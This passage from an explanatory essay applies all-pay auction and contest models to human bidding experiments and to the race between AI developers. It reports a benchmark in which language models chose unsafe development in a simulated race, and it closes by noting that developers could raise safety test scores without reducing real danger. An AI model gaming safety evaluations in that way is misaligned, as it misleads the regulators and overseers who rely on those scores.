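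The many bids of zero also count against the idea that people are reluctant to sit out. The students in Lugovskyy's experiment made the lowest possible bid at least 24 per cent of the time in every version, whereas bidders would almost never do this in the equilibrium where all four use the same strategy.

Regret can push bids in either direction. A loser may wish to have bid nothing, or may discover that a slightly higher bid would have won at a profit. The second kind of regret requires knowing the winning bid, so Hyndman, Ozbay and Sujarittanonta, in *Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents*, told losers the winning bid in some sessions but not others. Pairs of students bid for a prize that each valued privately at between 0 and 100. Theory predicted that the two bids would total 33.3 on average. The actual average was 50.8 when losers were not told the winning bid, and it rose to 65.4 when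 they were. The information also reduced the share of zero bids from 24 to 12.5 per cent, and people who learned that they could have won profitably tended to bid more in the next round.

Regret thus seems to add to overbidding when losers see what the winner bid, as they did in Lugovskyy's experiment. It does not explain the total of 50.8, because those losers did not see the winning bid. They could only wish they had bid nothing, which should have brought the total below 33.3.

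Hyndman and colleagues consider risk aversion the best explanation for that remaining excess. In theory, risk-averse people with high private values bid more than the equilibrium for risk-neutral bidders, and those with low values bid less. The students with high values did overbid. But contrary to the prediction, those with values below 20 also overbid when they did not see the winning bid. They bid 4.0 on average, while the equilibrium average for such values is about 0.7. Nearly half of them bid zero, so the high average came from the rest. Davis and Reilly rejected risk aversion as an explanation for overbidding in auctions where everyone knows the prize's value.

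People may enjoy winning itself. At the end of another of Sheremeta's Tullock contests, participants could bid for a prize worth nothing, and more than 40 per cent of them did. Those who bid more for the worthless prize had also tended to bid more for a prize of 120. Enjoyment of winning can help explain why people bid more than a prize is worth, but it should also have raised bids in Allison's contests, where three people competed for two prizes and bid too little. Perhaps people enjoy winning less when two out of three win.

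There is less evidence for spite. Some answers to Lugovskyy's survey after the experiment suggested spite or revenge. But students can take revenge on a particular rival only if they meet again, and students in changing groups bid at least as much overall as those in fixed groups. A general wish to see others lose would not depend on meeting them again, but none of these experiments isolates its effect.

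### Simulated AI races

Two experiments from 2026 study a race between companies developing AI. In Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people recruited online each played a company. In every round, a safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately. If both companies chose the safe option, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose the unsafe one, each earned 2. If only one chose the unsafe option, it earned 2.4 units and its rival earned 0.6. After five rounds, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round, and the company in front at the end won 100 units.

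A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the company had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The loser always kept its earnings. These rules are nearly the reverse of an all-pay auction, so the experiment cannot show whether competitors overspend. It does show how people react to a rival during a race, which can't be observed when each person makes a single sealed bid.

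The analysis covers 338 people. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the two higher risks, and found no difference. People's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices.

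The rival's last choice mattered more. For a player who had chosen safe development in the previous round, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. Players who were behind chose unsafe more often if both sides had just played safe, but this result was barely significant and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. Both findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance.

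Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed it as a benchmark for language models. When mistakes are rare, the model predicts unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three levels of risk. People's actual choices varied far less with the risk.

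Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race, collecting 60 records of play from each. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the 56 per cent for people. Individual people varied widely in how they played, while most of the models kept to a narrow range.

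The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt. Five of the seven played with prompts that described their company's executive as anything from very cautious to very risk-seeking, and going from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised the unsafe share by 50 to 98 percentage points. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The seven models may well do better, but they did not take that test, so it is hard to tell whether they were responding to the incentives of the race or to the wording of the prompt.

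## How well does the all-pay auction describe the race to build advanced AI?

Economists used the all-pay auction to study research races long before they applied it to AI. Baye and colleagues cite Partha Dasgupta's 1986 work on technological competition as an early example. Some versions of the model have equal rivals, while others give an incumbent an advantage over several identical challengers.

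In 2020, the economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modelled the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can handle any problem a human can, as an all-pay contest. They assume that the first AGI will dominate all earlier AI, so the winner takes everything. But their model is not strictly an all-pay auction, because the highest spender can lose and the research may prove too hard for anyone. A team that spends x against a rival that spends y succeeds with probability

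a × x / (b + x + y)

where a is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows and b measures the difficulty of the research. Each team maximises its chance of winning, rather than its profit, as long as it breaks even on average.

Only the most competitive team then enters. Suppose the prize is worth 100, b is 20 for both teams, and a is 0.8 for the stronger team and 0.6 for the weaker. The stronger team spends 60 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so it just breaks even. The weaker team would lose money on any investment, so it stays out. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of teams competing for AGI is unlikely to be large.

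This conclusion depends on what the teams want. If the stronger team cared about profit, it would spend less, and a rival could enter the race. Naudé and Dimitri's formulas imply that, in this example, the stronger team would spend 15 and the weaker team would spend 25.

Naudé and Dimitri propose a tax on AGI that is higher for systems less "friendly" to human interests. In the example, an expected tax of 50 per cent would cut the stronger team's spending from 60 to 20, and a 75 per cent tax would end the race. They also want governments to change patent law, to buy AI research under contracts that require safeguards, and to offer prizes for advanced but not dominant AI. In their model, these prizes increase investment and make AGI more likely. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack note that the model does not deal with safety. Its teams choose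 how much to spend but not how carefully to work, so it cannot show whether a tax or a prize would make AGI safer.

### Would rivals spend the whole prize?

The all-pay auction supports the popular argument that companies competing to build AGI will together spend everything it is worth, but only if the companies are equal rivals. For example, two labs that both value AGI at 100 will together spend 100 on average. If one of them values it at only 60, the formulas for unequal bidders give average spending of 18 for that lab and 30 for the stronger one, a total of 48. The stronger lab's expected profit is then 40. Better researchers or cheaper computing power would give a lab the same kind of advantage.

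Companies' spending is easier to observe than the value of the prize. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned more than $630 billion of capital spending for the year, increasingly concentrated on computing for AI. By October, the plans it reported for the same companies totaled as much as $740 billion. But nobody knows what winning would be worth. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a report from CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, warns that the winner of the AI race may end up with impressive technology but little practical benefit. Without a value for the prize, the spending figures can't show how much of it the companies are using up, but one can still ask whether the auction's assumptions hold.

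### Is there only one winner?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell advanced models, so a lab that loses the lead still has income. According to *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2012), the finding that rivals invest too much in research depends critically on the winner taking everything. When patents protect the winner only imperfectly, the loser can earn something by imitation.

Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 40 regardless of what it spent. Two equal labs then compete only for the difference of 60, so on average they spend 60 in total and each comes out 40 ahead. But a lab has to build something before it can sell anything. If it must invest to have a chance at the smaller prize, as in Naudé and Dimitri's model, that prize can increase spending. AI seems closer to this case, so the presence of several successful labs does not imply that they will spend less. We also can't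 tell from their current sales whether a much more powerful system would leave room for rivals.

### Does the highest spender win?

Amazon announced the largest budget of the four companies in 2026, but few people would say it has the best AI models. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon rents much of its computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic. Still, a lab can outspend its rival and lose because research is uncertain.

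In a Tullock contest, the lab that spends the most can still lose. In the simplest form, a lab's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a lab that spends twice as much as its only rival wins two times in three. If two labs each value the prize at $100, each spends $25, for a total of half the prize, and has an expected profit of $25. Neither gains by spending more, because another dollar would raise its chance of winning by about 1 percentage point, which is worth about a dollar. If the labs value the prize at $100 and $60, they spend about $23 and $14.

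Total spending depends on how strongly money affects the result. If doubling one's spending relative to the rival's quadruples the odds of winning instead of doubling them, two equal labs together spend the whole 100. Baye and colleagues point out that as this effect grows without limit, even a tiny advantage in spending becomes decisive and the contest becomes an all-pay auction. Total spending also rises with the number of rivals. In the simplest form of the contest, five equal labs together spend 80 and ten spend 90.

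Even when luck matters, rivals can together spend as much as the prize is worth if they can keep trying. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, study rivals who pay for one attempt at a time and see each result before deciding whether to try again. The best result wins a fixed prize. If the prize is 100 and an attempt costs 5, each of two labs continues until it has a result in the top 10 per cent of what an attempt can produce. This takes ten attempts on average, so each lab spends an average of 50 and the two together spend 100. With four labs, each stops once it has a result in the top 20 per cent and spends an average of 25, so the total is still 100.

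A limit on the number of attempts changes this. If each of the two labs could try only three times, together they would spend at most 30 and keep at least 70. Such a limit is plausible for the largest AI training runs, which take months and need scarce computing power. Ozdenoren and Erkurt also say that AI labs fit their model only loosely, because a better result is worth more in itself and several labs can profit.

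A race with several stages often discourages whoever falls behind. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, model two rivals fighting a series of battles for one prize. If the prize is 100, each battle is a simple Tullock contest, and the first to win two battles takes the prize, their formulas imply that each rival spends about 16 in the first battle. In the second, the leader spends 14 and the trailing rival only 5. Total spending averages 64, which is more than in a single contest, but Deng and colleagues prove that a longer best-of series never comes close to using up the whole prize.

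Total spending can again approach the full value of the prize when leads are easy to reverse. If a lab has to win two battles in a row, the winner of the first battle wins the prize 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent in the best-of-three contest. The trailing lab therefore has more reason to keep fighting, and total spending rises to 68. As the required number of consecutive wins grows, the total approaches 100. The AI race resembles this contest if each generation of models gives a trailing lab a good chance to catch up, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have overtaken one another several times. If the best models start to speed up their developer's research enough to make its lead permanent, then under the auction model rivals would cut their spending.

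### Is the spending lost, and do rivals move at once?

A lab that loses still owns its data centres, which it can sell, rent out or use for something else. Suppose two equal labs can each recover 40 per cent of what they spend, whether they win or lose. A dollar of investment then costs 60 cents, so in an all-pay auction for a prize worth $100 they together invest about $167 on average and recover $67, leaving a net cost of $100. Total investment can therefore exceed the value of the prize even if the net cost does not.

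AI hardware may resell for little just when a lab needs the money. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, warns that the hardware is specialised and that many firms may have to sell it at once in a bust. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, says dominant firms could then absorb their rivals, as happened with the railroads. If so, the survivors would get the losers' assets cheaply, which would make surviving more valuable than it is in the all-pay auction model.

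In the auction, bids are also simultaneous, whereas AI companies announce budgets and respond to each other. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the stronger lab and 60 to the weaker one. The stronger lab could publicly commit just over 60 and keep the weaker one out. Its expected gain would still be about 40, but total spending would rise from 48 to about 60. If the weaker lab had to commit first, it would spend nothing, because the stronger lab could profitably top any bid up to 60, and the stronger lab would win for almost nothing.

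In a Tullock contest, moving in turn tends to increase spending when there are many rivals. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that five to ten rivals who see what earlier ones have spent will together spend almost as much as the prize is worth. A public race could therefore be much cheaper or much more expensive than a sealed-bid auction, depending on who can commit first and whether the highest spender is sure to win.

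### How much does the race add?

The BIS paper models AI firms that compete for a few dominant positions and finance much of their investment with debt and stakes in one another. Using company accounts and disclosed deals, it estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times that level when customers respond less to price.

These figures do not measure dissipation. Firms can invest more than is good for society while spending far less than the prize is worth to them, because part of what each firm hopes to win is business its rivals would otherwise get. The gap between the two estimates also shows how much they depend on demand for AI services that hardly exist yet.

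In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) studies speed instead of money. In the model, three labs divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable models. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys what all of them have at stake. The competing labs finish in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 per cent.

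Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that competing labs choose to put half their computing power into capability research, the share that produces an 18-month race. At that share, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Without the contest, the labs' impatience and disregard for the risk they impose on others would make them refuse the delay only if it reduced the hazard by less than 0.75 points. Gan attributes the difference to the contest. The model shows how strong competition would have to be to explain an 18-month race, but it is not independent evidence that competition is that strong. If the fastest possible race took less than about 13 months, no strength of competition would fit the assumed research share.

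The contest's contribution to the risk is also hard to measure. Removing the contest before the disregard for others' risk closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest's share of the gap is 65 per cent. That average falls to 44 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but leaves each lab free to develop as fast as it likes. In Gan's model, the accord therefore causes no slowdown, because each lab gains as much from going faster as it did before.

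### What if everyone can lose?

In an all-pay auction, a bidder can always stay out and lose nothing, but a lab that leaves the AI race may still suffer from a disaster that a rival causes. This risk changes the lab's reasons for competing.

A 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which Bova and colleagues extend, closely resembles an auction in which labs bid by giving up safety. A lab's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. Suppose all the labs know each other's capabilities, the strongest is 0.3 ahead of the next, and each lab considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The strongest lab then wins with a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the labs considered a rival's victory only half as bad, the chance would fall to 40 per cent.

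Bova and colleagues examine a "windfall clause", under which developers promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. Suppose the labs in the first case pledge half of these profits to causes, and value the money given at 80 per cent of what it would be worth if they kept it. Losing then matters less, and the risk of disaster falls from 70 to 46 per cent. The promise works only if the labs believe that a winner with enormous power would keep it.

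In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry shifts towards speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This cannot happen in the equilibrium of an all-pay auction, where every bidder's expected payoff is at least zero.

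*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop developing a technology. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ends all profits depends only on whichever firm is further ahead, and it disappears once both have stopped. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 3 per cent if its rival stood still. If that month carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster, the firm wants to continue whatever its rival does. If the risk is 4 per cent, the firm prefers to stop if its rival also stops. If the rival continues, stopping gives up profits without removing the danger.

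The problem then becomes one of coordination. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve.

If each firm can see immediately whether the other has stopped, the race in the model goes no further than this point, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and then want to stop as well. With slow or unreliable information, both may continue until disaster strikes. Each would also like to stop second, as in a war of attrition. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, both race to disaster. Faster detection does not always help, because it can tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Monitoring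 therefore has to be fast enough to make this wait very short.

### An auction for safety

An all-pay auction could also reward caution. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator set a minimum safety score and offer a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval, for safer models. Each developer decides how much to spend on safety, then submits its model. The regulator rejects any model below the minimum and pairs the rest at random. Both developers in a pair may release their models, but only the one with the higher score gets the premium, and neither gets back what it spent on safety.

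A minimum alone gives developers no reason to exceed it. Suppose reaching the minimum costs 20, and two paired developers both value the premium at 30 and know this. They compete for the premium as in an ordinary all-pay auction, each adding between 0 and 30, so average spending rises from 20 to 35. In the proposal, developers do not know each other's values or whom they will face. Bornstein and colleagues report that, in simulations, their auction increased compliance by 20 per cent and participation by 15 per cent compared with simpler rules.

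The scheme assumes that a regulator can measure safety on a single scale, that more spending always buys a higher score, and that the relation between spending and safety is the same for every developer. Bornstein and colleagues point to pollution permits and to tests in which larger AI models resisted attacks better. But the models of AI races discussed above concern dangers such as loss of control, which a regulator may be unable to measure before they occur. If the score misses these dangers, developers could compete hard for the premium by improving their test results without reducing the danger.
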